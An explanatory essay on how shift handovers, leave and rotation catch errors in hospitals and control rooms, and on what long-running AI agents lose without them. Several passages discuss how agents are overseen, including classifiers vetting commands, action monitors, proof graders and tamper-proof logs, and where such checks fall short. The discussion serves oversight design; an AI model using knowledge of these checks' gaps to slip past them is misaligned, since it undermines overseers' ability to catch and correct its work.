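# Shift Handovers, Leave and Job Rotation as Error Checks, and What Continuous AI Agents Need Instead

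## Why shifts, leave and rotation act as checks, and why AI agents lack them

A handover ("handoff" in American hospitals) is the transfer of a task to another worker, along with the information and responsibility that go with it. Nurses and plant operators hand over their work at the end of a shift, and office staff do so when they go on leave or move to another post. The official purpose is continuity, which requires the next person to know enough to carry on. But a handover also puts the work in front of someone who did not do it, and that person sometimes finds a mistake or a theft. AI agents, in which a language model carries out long tasks largely by itself, can now work for days without tiring or stopping at the end of a shift. It is still unclear how much checking is lost without these handovers, and what could replace it.

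At seven in the morning, a day-shift nurse on a hospital ward meets the night nurse at the first bed. If the ward uses a checklist like Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Bedside Shift/Handover Report Checklist* (2021), they discuss the patient's condition and recent changes in front of the patient, who may add something. Then they check the drip sites, tubing and any wounds, both sign for the drips, and count the controlled drugs. The Alabama Department of Mental Health's *Shift to Shift Count Sheet* (2025) has space for two signatures at every count, and staff must report any discrepancy immediately. Around noon, a colleague looks after her patients while she eats. At seven in the evening she goes round the beds again, this time answering the incoming nurse's questions. Next month somebody else does her job while she takes two weeks' leave, and in the autumn she moves to another ward.

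Shift handovers, leave and job rotation each create a review point, when someone else, or the same worker starting afresh, examines the state of the work. Few people on a hospital ward would call most of these inspections.

### Four things a break in the work can do

Review points help in several ways at once, but a substitute designed for an AI agent might provide only one of them.

Someone who has spent ten hours treating a patient for one condition tends to interpret each new sign in light of that diagnosis, while a newcomer has no commitment to it. For *Anybody on this list that you're more worried about?*, O'Brien, Flanagan and colleagues recorded handovers at one US veterans' hospital in 2010 and classified 507 questions. Incoming staff asked 461 of them, ten times as many as outgoing staff. Nearly half of all the questions concerned the patient's present state and 38% the tasks of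 the coming shift. Only about 12% concerned the reasoning behind the care, and some of those were openly sceptical. When one doctor explained that a fever had gone down without treatment and that the patient was probably not infected, the incoming doctor asked, "No culture, nothing?" The incoming doctor was testing the diagnosis, as a newly arrived supervisor did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The recordings show that handovers give newcomers an opportunity to do this, but the study did not count how many errors were corrected as a result.

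The person leaving has to explain the work, and putting an assumption into words may show that it is weak. This starts before the conversation, as HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, counts preparation by outgoing staff as the first part of a handover. A review of nearly 400 articles by Patterson and Wears, summarised in PSNet's *Patient handoffs* (2017), found seven functions of handovers in medicine. Lane-Fall's *What is a handoff?* (2017) describes one of them, "resilience", as coming from cross-checking assumptions. It adds that Patterson and Wears warn against reforms that treat a handover purely as a transfer of information. Even a complete written note could leave the person taking over with no chance to ask about the reasons behind it.

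A worker's absence can expose problems that conversation cannot. A bank clerk who hides a theft by using later deposits to fill the gap has to keep doing so. If the clerk is away for two weeks, a customer puzzled by their account will reach a colleague instead. Bank rules on compulsory leave rely on this. Absence also exposes innocent workarounds. If one employee corrects a faulty spreadsheet by hand every morning, colleagues may not find out about the fault until that employee is away.

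Knowing that a successor will come can also make people more careful. *Clinical Best Practices*, a guidance note on controlled drugs in nursing homes, warns that if a nurse leaves before the count and the next nurse finds a card of medication missing, both fall under suspicion. Each therefore has a reason to stay for the count and to keep the log accurate all day. An emergency department described in Relias Media's *Stop errors with bedside reports at change of shift* introduced bedside reports partly to hold the previous shift accountable. This effect would work even on days when the incoming nurse checks nothing, so long as the outgoing nurse thinks she might. Of the four effects, it is the hardest to measure, and these sources offer it as a motive without giving figures.

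Some review points, such as the drug count and compulsory leave, are deliberate controls, but most exist because people get tired, and the checking is a by-product. When American hospitals restricted the hours of doctors in training, the number of shift changes went up, according to *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*. This also led to more second opinions, which may have been useful. Berlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More May Be Better*, studied 87 newborns with an abdominal wall defect at one hospital and found that those with more handovers per day went home sooner. The researchers suggest that incoming staff caught complications earlier. The evidence is weak because handovers per day are calculated by dividing by the length of stay, which can by itself produce a correlation between the two. The researchers also could not tell what anyone had said at the handovers.

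Error checking is a by-product of shift handovers, but handovers still take time. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) estimates that a handover at an industrial plant may last up to 30 minutes, or about 4% of a twelve-hour shift. The plant needs that time anyway, because the night crew must know which valves are open, so nobody has to justify the expense as error detection.

### What an AI agent is

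A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model information, runs the tools and controls when the model stops. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares the harness to scaffolding.

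*Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent must compare eight organisms that biologists use to study ageing, from yeast to the rhesus monkey. The agent reads a review article on each in turn and takes notes. The articles, the notes and the record of its earlier steps all accumulate in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The articles alone total about 329,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be more than the window holds. Models also recall details less reliably as the window fills, well before they reach the limit.

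So the harness has to make room in the context window. With compaction, it replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and the same run continues. With a context reset, it ends the run and starts a new one with an empty window and a written note of where things stand. Anthropic adopted resets for a model that did badly on long tasks with compaction alone. It says a reset lets the next agent start fresh, but the note has to contain enough for that agent to pick up the work.

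Suppose the agent in He's example misreads the killifish article and records a lifespan of four to six years, when the article gives months. Compaction may drop the article and keep the wrong figure without anyone checking it. After a reset, the new run reads the wrong figure in the note and continues from it, again without a check, unless its instructions require it to check the source.

Agents do hand over work, and often. Osmani argues in *Long-running Agents* that a 24-hour run will not fit in any foreseeable context window, and borrows Anthropic's comparison with engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. But an agent has no colleague to question at the handover. In one research prototype at Anthropic, the harness starts a new session in a fresh container whenever the old one ends. The new session usually takes up the next most obvious problem. No one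 asks why the old session did what it did, and that session is no longer running to provide an explanation.

### Runs of a night, a day and eleven days

The clearest figures on how long agents work come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in August 2026 a team of agents translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work from 7 to 17 August. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents and one researcher produced 13 million lines over 11 days. Anthropic reports that the researcher, Tianyi Peng, limited his mathematical input to occasional high-level instructions, such as a request to finish one theorem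 soon. A control room on twelve-hour shifts would have had about twenty shift handovers in that time.

Anthropic then repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, which took 28.7 hours without steering from researchers. The agents had some help, including 47 lemmas proved in the earlier work, and the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

Commercial runs are shorter, and the published accounts of them are less exact. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, leaves agents working overnight. Yusuke Kaji, who manages AI for its business divisions, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that with earlier models a wrong first step could waste a five-hour or day-long job, and that only a person checking in could catch it. He says the newer model, Claude Fable 5, notices its mistakes "before I point it out at 2 a.m. or 3 a.m." This is a customer's testimonial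 on the seller's website and gives no error counts, but it suggests that customers value not having to get up at night to check on agents.

Long runs need protection against crashes, so software engineers store copies of a program's progress from which it can resume. They call such a copy a "checkpoint", but "saved state" is a safer term because nobody has to inspect the copy. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) illustrates a version of this with an agent that orders parts for a factory. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The system records each step that involves the outside world. If the program crashes in the second week, it runs again, skips the steps it has completed and rebuilds its state from the record.

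If the agent chose the wrong part on the first day, the rebuilt agent keeps that mistake. Prakash titles one section of the article "Durable is not the same as correct". Saved state makes the work more continuous, which removes an interruption that might have led somebody to check it. The manager's approval is the review point in this example, but it covers the price, and the manager might not notice a wrong part number.

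### Do agents get less checking than people, or more?

Shift changes give a hospital ward a second look at its work whether or not the manager values one. With an agent, somebody has to design a stop for review, pay for it and defend it to colleagues who would rather have the result by morning. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the broader point that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, while agents can work for longer than people. Anthropic also says that "Adding more agents doesn't add judgment," but the Rakuten account shows the pressure to let them run without stops. Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster, and Kaji calls freedom from mid-run steering the biggest productivity gain.

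Defenders of agents can reply that software can watch an agent more closely than any hospital has ever watched a nurse. In Martin's account of the 1,000-agent run, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed every action the team took, a grader checked the proofs that agents submitted, and Lean checked the logic line by line. Human handovers are also less reliable than people tend to remember. In 1983 the Sellafield nuclear site discharged highly radioactive liquor into the sea after a failure of communication between shifts, according to HSE, which also names a failed shift handover as one of the many factors in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. *Handoff Communications* (Gardner, 2017) analysed data in which Pennsylvania's health facilities reported 1,565 events related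 to handovers. If a shift change is an erratic check that also garbles information, replacing it with a complete log and automatic tests looks worthwhile.

Much depends on what the tests check. Lean can verify that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the proven statement is the intended theorem, so Anthropic used a separate program to compare that statement with the one in Lean's main public library. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The classifier and the monitor were meant to keep the agents within bounds, not to assess whether the plan made sense. Line-by-line tests would not have fixed the early attempts at the Fermat proof, which failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work recovered after the researchers moved it to a different platform.

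The defenders have the stronger argument on concealment, because recording every action in a log the agent cannot alter removes the need for a two-week absence to expose it. A fresh viewpoint is harder to automate, because someone who does not share the agent's assumptions still has to read the log.

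## How newcomers correct wrong diagnoses in control rooms

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is the usual example of a newcomer correcting a diagnosis that a whole crew had accepted. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and for more than two hours the people in the control room believed it was shut. Then a shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve, and the leak stopped. The official inquiries mostly support this account, but the fuel had already overheated by then, and an earlier newcomer had looked at the same instruments without finding the fault.

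### The valve at Three Mile Island

In *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, Ahearne sets out the sequence from the records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where he was a commissioner at the time. At about four in the morning, the main pumps feeding water to a steam generator stopped, and the reactor's cooling water began to heat up. As the water's pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let some out, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far the equipment had worked as designed, but the reactor still needed water because nuclear fuel goes on giving off heat after a shutdown, in this case about as much as a 55-megawatt reactor produces. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and water kept escaping.

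The control panel light for this valve showed the command sent to it, not its actual position. The light went out when the control system cut the power that held the valve open, and the crew thought the valve had shut. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987), a study of how operators reason in emergencies, says that a valve's commanded position is weaker evidence than its actual position. It also notes that people who strongly expect a state may accept less evidence for it. The crew expected the valve to be closed because relief valves close when the pressure drops.

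A second reading misled them more seriously. The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds both water and steam, and operators used the water level in that tank to judge how much water the whole system held. When the top of the tank leaks, water rises towards the leak, so the level goes up while the system empties. An emergency system had automatically started injecting cold water. The crew saw the level climbing and feared that the tank would fill completely and that they would lose control of the pressure, so they followed their training and shut off one injection pump and throttled back the other.

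Evidence against their view then accumulated for two hours. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and had just opened, so the crew had an explanation for the heat. About eight minutes into the accident, a pump started clearing water from the sump at the bottom of the containment building, and three minutes later the sump overflowed. About twenty minutes after that, the operators turned the pump off. It had moved more than 8,000 gallons, but they still did not conclude that the reactor was losing water. After an hour and a quarter, the four big pumps that circulate the cooling water began to shake because they were pushing a mixture of water and steam. The operators shut down two of them, and half an hour later the other two. By six o'clock, alarms showed radioactive gas in the containment building.

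Around that time the shift supervisor, Brian Mehler, came in. Within twenty minutes, by Ahearne's account, he had concluded that the relief valve was stuck open, and he closed a block valve on the same line. He had the same instruments as the crew. Low pressure together with a full pressurizer fits a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Closing the block valve was a quick way to test for one, and someone could reopen it if the guess was wrong.

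A later retelling of how the valve came to be closed is more dramatic than the testimony. In Chemical Processing's *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry* (2024), Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer who has worked at Three Mile Island, describes a supervisor who ordered the valve closed, heard from the crew that it was not the problem, and told them to close it anyway. Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty, told the President's Commission on the accident that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested closing it. In another version, the closure followed from a question that the reactor manufacturer's representative asked by telephone at about the same time. In both versions, someone who had not been in the room when the crew made its diagnosis prompted the closure.

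Mehler was not the first newcomer to arrive, which complicates the usual moral. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, had reached the control room before five. He later testified that he had never seen the pressurizer so full while the pressure was so low. He was right to be puzzled by this, but he did not trace it to the open valve. Ahearne counts him among the staff who had been present for one to two hours without working out what was happening. So at least two people with some seniority came to the problem fresh, and one of them solved it.

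The accident continued after the valve closed, contrary to Strobhar's account. More than 30,000 gallons of coolant had escaped, the top of the core had been uncovered, and much of the upper fuel was already turning to rubble. Another 25 minutes passed before anyone restarted a reactor coolant pump. Mehler's diagnosis would have helped far more at 4:30 a.m. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a repost of the commission's account, states that if the operators had closed the backup valve in time, or left the injection pumps running, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner.

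### What counts as a fixation error

A fixation error is holding to a first diagnosis although later evidence contradicts it. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by David Woods and his co-authors, uses the term only when the behaviour persists over time and there were cues that could have led to a revision if somebody had noticed them and read them properly. The first diagnosis is usually sensible given the partial evidence available early on, and the problem is the failure to revise it as the situation changes. Language models that work from a record of their own earlier steps may be susceptible to something similar.

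Strobhar describes a wrong diagnosis he made during a training exercise on a refinery unit. He saw erratic flow through a heater and decided that a pump was cavitating (vapour bubbles were forming in it). The normal level reading did not fit this diagnosis, so he decided that the level instrument was faulty. Then the reactor pressure began to spike, which he could not explain and ignored. The real cause was water in the feed, which would flash into steam in the heater and account for all three observations. He already knew how water behaves in a hot heater, but he needed somebody to ask what he would expect to see if water were the cause.

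Véronique De Keyser and Woods sorted such cases into three patterns. In "everything but that", operators jump between many hypotheses without trying the correct one, so their behaviour looks incoherent from outside. In "this and nothing else", they stick to one strategy and repeat the same action or recheck the same reading, often noticing that it has no effect. In "everything is O.K.", they don't react to the change and explain away each sign of trouble. The Three Mile Island crew seems to have shown the second pattern when they kept trying to bring down the pressurizer level, and the third in how they treated the valve.

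A crew stuck on one strategy needs someone to propose a second hypothesis, while a crew that believes nothing is wrong first needs someone to take the alarms at face value. A newcomer who is told "it's only the sensor" may never do so. Strobhar mentions a plant where a low-oxygen alarm had gone off about ten times, and each time an operator went to look and found nothing. The next time, the alarm was real and a worker died.

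Operators can make errors by changing their minds too readily as well as too slowly. Woods, Roth and Pople built a computer simulation of an operator's reasoning in which a new signal has to pass a threshold before it interrupts the current line of thought. If the threshold is too high, the simulated operator ignores new signals and fixates. Woods, Roth and Pople give the example of the airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1972 while its crew was occupied with a landing-gear light. If the threshold is too low, the operator drops each problem for the next and finishes none, an error known as vagabonding. A control room in trouble produces far more signals than anyone can follow up, and some are false. A newcomer can use a lower threshold than the operators on shift, because they are keeping the plant going in the meantime.

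Three Mile Island fits the definition of fixation less neatly than the literature implies. Woods and his co-authors distinguish fixation from lack of knowledge, but Ahearne writes that these operators did not really understand what went on in a reactor, or what the pressurizer valve did. If he is right, some of what is called fixation was poor training, and somebody better trained might have found the fault without being new to it. The evidence from this case is mixed. Mehler presumably had much the same training as the crew, which suggests that coming to the problem fresh helped, but Kunder's failure is evidence against that explanation.

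Hindsight also distorts how people read these cases. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes experiments in which people who had learned the outcome of an event rated that outcome as more likely than other people did, even after being warned about the bias. In another study, anaesthetists judged identical care to be substandard when the patient had done badly and acceptable when the patient had not. Anyone reading about Three Mile Island already knows about the valve, so the overflowing sump looks like an obvious sign of a leak, but for the crew it was one of many anomalies. The same bias makes newcomers seem better at diagnosis than they are, since people retell the story of the supervisor who suspected the right valve and have little reason to retell the story of one who suspected the wrong valve.

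### Slips and wrong diagnoses in the simulator

Simulators avoid some of these problems because an observer can watch many crews face the same fault and record what they all do. In a 1984 study, Woods analysed 99 simulated nuclear emergencies in which 23 experienced crews dealt with eight different events. He distinguished slips, where operators understand the situation but carry out the action wrongly, for instance by turning the wrong switch, from wrong diagnoses, where they misunderstand the situation and correctly carry out an action that doesn't fit it.

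The crews caught about half of their own slips but none of their own wrong diagnoses. Only people from outside the crew corrected any of the wrong diagnoses. *Behind Human Error* states the general finding a little more cautiously, saying that it "usually takes a person with a fresh point of view" to break a team or an individual out of a fixation.

There is good reason to expect a gap like the one between half and none. Someone who turns the wrong switch can notice that the result differs from what they intended, but someone who acts on a wrong diagnosis gets the result they intended. At Three Mile Island, the crew wanted less water going into the reactor, and they achieved that. To find their error, they would have had to question that intention while still relying on the understanding of the plant that had led them to it.

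This is the strongest evidence that a second person does something the first cannot easily do alone, but it has limits. Each crew took part in about four runs on average, so the 99 runs are not 99 independent tests. A simulator run also lasts hours at most, so it does not show whether a crew would have corrected itself after a meal or a night's sleep. Most importantly, a tally of who made the corrections does not give the success rate for outsiders. That would require counting every outsider who entered, including those who, like Kunder, looked around, accepted the crew's account and joined in.

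### An adviser on every shift

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to supply a fresh view deliberately by requiring every plant to have a shift technical advisor. This person had an engineering education and special training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The job was to assess what was happening and advise the shift supervisor, without operating the controls. The advisor did not have to stay in the control room but had to be able to get there within ten minutes.

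The early test results were disappointing. Researchers from General Physics Corporation and Oak Ridge National Laboratory put crews through four simulated emergencies, and in *Simulator experiments* (1984) they reported that the adviser's presence had no significant effect on overall team performance. (Crews led by less experienced senior operators tended to finish their tasks faster, though finishing fast is not the same as being right.)

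The role may not work, or the test may have been unable to show that it does. An adviser meant to break a fixation has nothing to correct in a crew that has diagnosed the fault correctly, and a measure of overall performance will mostly reflect such crews. To test the role properly, researchers would need faults chosen to mislead and enough crews that are misled by them. *Behind Human Error* describes such faults as garden-path problems, in which strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later cues point to the right one.

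Still, the result fits the suspicion that an adviser who is on shift from the beginning no longer has a fresh view after an hour. Such an adviser has different training and duties from the crew, but sees the same alarms in the same order and hears the crew's explanation of each one as it comes. The ten-minute rule may have preserved more of the intended effect than a permanent seat in the control room would have, because an adviser who arrives during an emergency has to ask what is going on. In 1985 the commission allowed plants to combine the post with that of a senior operator, which put engineering knowledge on the shift but gave the adviser's role to someone who was also helping to run the plant.

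*Behind Human Error* lists other ways to get an independent view. Organisations have brought in a person with a different background, had some team members assess the situation separately from the rest, and appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the group's assessment. They have also tried better displays, because poor feedback about the state of the plant often contributes to fixation. The crew at Three Mile Island might not have needed a newcomer if an indicator light had shown the valve's actual position.

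### Piper Alpha and Texas City

A shift change can also create the wrong diagnosis. Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had two pumps for condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. During the day shift on 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service. A maintenance team had removed its pressure safety valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. They could not finish that evening, so they suspended their permit, the form that authorises a job and warns other people about it. The suspended permit went to the safety office instead of the control room.

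Shortly before ten that night, pump B stopped and would not restart. Without condensate pumps, the platform stood to lose its gas supply and then its main electrical power. The night crew knew that pump A was down for maintenance but that its main overhaul had not begun, so returning it to service seemed reasonable. Nobody had told them that its safety valve was missing. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen concluded that they probably started the pump, and that condensate escaped past the plate and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people, including most of those who could have explained what happened, so Cullen had to infer much of this account.

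The night crew had no attachment to the day shift's view of the pump, but this did not help them, because the fact they needed was on a form in another room. The valve was missing from a spot some distance away, so someone standing at the pump would not readily have noticed.

A poor handover and a bad instrument both contributed to the refinery explosion at Texas City on 23 March 2005. Overnight, operators at the BP plant began filling a tall distillation tower to prepare it for startup. They filled it past the range its level gauge could measure, then stopped. The operator who had done most of this went home before the shift ended, leaving a one-line log entry with little more than a note that some of the feed had been brought into the unit. The day shift could not tell from the entry how full the tower was or which pipes already held liquid.

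The day crew started feeding the tower again and kept the outlet closed. The gauge covered roughly the bottom nine feet of the 170-foot tower, and it was faulty, so its reading drifted slowly down while the tower filled almost to the top. Early in the afternoon, liquid overflowed into the relief system, escaped and caught fire. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board found, among many other causes, that the control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on different screens. An operator who compared the two could have seen that far more was going in than coming out, but nothing in the log gave the new crew a reason to compare them.

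### What a newcomer has to have

Mehler succeeded by reading the instruments for himself. If he had asked the crew for a summary, they would have told him that the relief valve was shut and the system had too much water. At Texas City, independent access to the readings was not enough because the most obvious reading was false. A newcomer would have had to check it against a different kind of measurement. Someone who asks what an instrument is physically connected to will find it easier to distrust a light that shows only the command sent to a valve, or a gauge that has run out of range.

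An incoming crew needs to know what the last crew has opened, removed, bypassed or left half done, because some of this appears on no instrument. The last crew can pass on this information without passing on its diagnosis. For example, "We cut back the injection pumps at four minutes past" records an action, while "the system is too full" is an interpretation. If the crew passes on only its interpretation, the newcomer starts with the same fixation. Withholding everything to keep the newcomer's mind open repeats the handover failure at Piper Alpha. Hospitals use structured briefing formats to try to separate facts from interpretations, with mixed success.

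A newcomer who sees the fault also needs the authority to act on it. Mehler was a shift supervisor and could have the block valve closed without first persuading everybody. A junior operator with the same idea would have had to persuade people who had been thinking about the problem for two hours. Strobhar warns about control rooms where nobody questions the head operator. In such rooms, a correct suggestion may never be spoken. The shift technical advisor had the standing to speak but did not operate the controls. Authority matters less when the proposed test is easy and reversible, as closing the block valve was, because a sceptical crew loses little by trying it.

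Newcomers' remaining advantage, having no earlier decisions of their own to defend, is harder to arrange. The night crew at Three Mile Island could not accept that the valve was open without also accepting that they had reduced the water supply to a reactor that was running dry. Mehler had made none of those decisions. Newcomers can still have a stake in the diagnosis for other reasons. The night crew on Piper Alpha had no reason to defend the day shift's judgement, but they badly needed a working pump.

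## What hospital handovers catch and what they lose

Emergencies in control rooms are rare, so the evidence on newcomers there comes from a few accidents and some simulator runs. Hospital staff hand over patients every day, which has let researchers count errors across thousands of admissions. Teaching doctors to brief each other properly probably reduces errors. It is much less clear whether patients do better when somebody new takes over or when the same person stays. The one large randomised trial found no significant difference, while a far larger study without randomisation found worse outcomes when somebody new took over.

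### How a briefing can expose a wrong diagnosis

The best-studied format for medical handovers is I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. Evening handovers are particularly risky because, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out, a doctor on night duty looks after more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision.

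Suppose an eight-year-old girl comes to hospital at noon after two days of vomiting and stomach pain. The day doctor diagnoses gastroenteritis, a stomach infection, and admits her so that nurses can give her small drinks and watch her. In fact she has undiagnosed diabetes. Her high blood sugar makes her lose too much water in her urine, and acids building up in her blood make her vomit and breathe fast. Small drinks will not cure this, and by morning she could be dangerously ill.

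At six in the evening the day doctor starts with illness severity and calls the girl "stable", which tells the night doctor how much to worry about her. Next he gives the patient summary, which covers the events that led to her admission, her time on the ward, his assessment and the plan. He mentions the vomiting, the dry mouth and the fast breathing, and puts the breathing down to her being upset. Giving the summary makes him compare the findings with the diagnosis of gastroenteritis, and he notices that she has had no diarrhoea. This seems slightly odd to him, but many children with gastroenteritis vomit before the diarrhoea starts.

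His action list is to weigh her again at eight and to check that she is passing urine, because a dehydrated child passes little. He glances at the chart and adds that she has passed plenty so far, which he takes as good news. His contingency plan is for the night doctor to start a drip if she cannot keep her drinks down. In both the list and the plan, he assumes that his diagnosis is right.

The night doctor now has to summarise the case in her own words. She says that the girl has been vomiting for two days without diarrhoea, is dehydrated, is breathing fast and is passing a lot of urine. Stated in one sentence, these facts don't fit together, because a dehydrated child should pass little urine. She asks whether anyone has measured the girl's blood sugar. Nobody has, though the test needs only one drop of blood. When they do it, the reading is far above normal.

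The night doctor had no information that the day doctor lacked, but she had to put the case together from its parts and had no diagnosis of her own to defend. If she had repeated "stable, gastroenteritis, small drinks", an observer would have scored the restatement as complete and the mistake would have lasted through the night. A restatement can therefore pass on a fixation error as easily as it exposes one. Few of the questions O'Brien and colleagues recorded were about the reasoning behind the care, so the night doctor's question about blood sugar may be the least typical part of this example.

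Most research on these handover formats is about communication, not about catching a colleague's mistakes. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of the evidence on patient safety, notes that every article it included on handovers gave poor communication as the problem to solve. The formats are meant to keep information from being lost between one doctor and the next. They may also help the second doctor see what the first one missed, but few studies measure this separately.

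### The I-PASS study in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handover programme on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013.

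Besides the mnemonic, the programme included a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play for doctors in training, a computer course, and a campaign with posters and a logo. Senior doctors also watched the trainees' handovers and gave feedback. To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's records and orders five days a week, along with incident reports and daily surveys of the doctors. Two physicians then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the programme began. They agreed on about 70% of incidents and settled the others by discussion.

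Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Most of these errors did no harm. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, or about one fewer injury for every 70 children admitted. Injuries that no one could have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8 per 100. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from the children being less sick or the nurses looking less hard for trouble, since either would probably have lowered that figure too. The better handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, barely more than the 2.4 minutes before.

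A breakdown by type of error gives some idea of what the handovers caught. Wrong, late or missed diagnoses fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. Some of the errors prevented may have been like the case of the girl with diabetes. But a diagnosis can also come late because the night doctor never heard that a test result was due, and a handover that mentions the result prevents this without anyone questioning anything. Medication errors, the most common type, hardly changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to none, a drop so complete that it may reflect improvements in record-keeping or classification as well as better doctoring.

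Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant reduction in errors. At one of them, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could be chance. Doctors' spoken and written handovers improved at all nine hospitals, so better handovers did not reliably lead to fewer errors. The overall reduction would drop to about 17% without the hospital that had the largest fall, from 54.0 to 29.8.

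The 2025 handover chapter of AHRQ's evidence review rates the certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate. It covers ten studies of I-PASS or close variants. The two randomised studies found no significant effect on patients' outcomes, and nearly all the favourable evidence comes from the team that developed the format. AHRQ did not mark the evidence down further because the randomised trials tended to measure outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which a better briefing may rarely change, and because some hospitals may have adopted the mnemonic without all the training. It also raised its rating from low to moderate, partly because the theory is convincing and similar methods have worked in aviation. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the rating reflects the plausibility of the idea as well as the strength of the data.

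Evidence for other formats is thinner. SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) is older and simpler, and AHRQ rates the evidence for it as low-certainty. One German trial of an SBAR variant controlled unusually carefully for the effects of having a new device and being watched. Doctors on seven intensive-care wards used a handover checklist on a tablet computer at every shift change, and in the comparison periods they used the same tablet with a checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance. Among 1,038 admissions, the handover checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care, although patients' organs were working somewhat better in the first 24 hours.

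Doctors in the I-PASS study handed over their patients both before and after the programme, so the study compares better handovers with worse ones. It doesn't show how the children would have done if the same doctor had stayed with them. Nobody can run that comparison on a ward for long, because doctors have to sleep.

### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Surgery allows a more direct comparison. The anaesthetist, who keeps the patient unconscious and stable, can often stay until the surgeon has finished. Sometimes the anaesthetist's shift ends or they have another commitment, and a colleague takes over during the operation. Researchers can compare outcomes in the two groups of patients.

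Handovers between anaesthetists during a procedure used to be less common. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Tacit handover overt mishap*, anaesthetists around 1982 expected to stay for the whole procedure, as surgeons did. The article cites a classic study from that year that identified several kinds of error caused by poor handovers: a wrong drug or dose, a patient with too little circulating blood, and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for that patient.

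Early research on such incidents also recorded cases in which the relieving anaesthetist noticed that something was wrong. Researchers interviewed anaesthetists about mistakes and equipment failures, and found that changeovers at the first hospital exposed more incidents than they caused. In preliminary results from a second hospital, changeovers had caused as many incidents as they had helped to discover or correct. The researchers thought that the two hospitals probably transferred responsibility in different ways, and concluded that relief might be good practice only if staff did it properly.

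These counts are the most direct evidence that a newcomer in an operating theatre catches errors, because each case is a particular person finding a particular fault. They are weak evidence of whether handovers catch more errors than they cause. The anaesthetists reported what they remembered, and a colleague walking in and spotting a wrong dial is memorable. But if the outgoing anaesthetist forgets to mention an allergy and the patient reacts an hour later, people may blame the drug or the patient and never connect the reaction with the handover.

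Later studies used hospital records instead of memories. One covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 of these operations, one anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

But the patients differed in other ways. Operations with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the rest. They were more often urgent (42% compared with 27%) and nearly three times as likely to be on the brain or the structures around it. The researchers used weighting to correct for such differences. For each patient, they estimated the probability p of a handover, given the type of operation and the patient's characteristics. They then weighted patients who had a handover by 1/p and the others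 by 1/(1 − p), so that the weighted groups resembled each other in age, illness, type of surgery and length of operation.

After weighting, the gap shrank from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8, which is still large. If the handovers caused the difference, one extra patient in every 15 who had a handover died, was readmitted or had a major complication. The researchers recommended minimizing unnecessary handovers.

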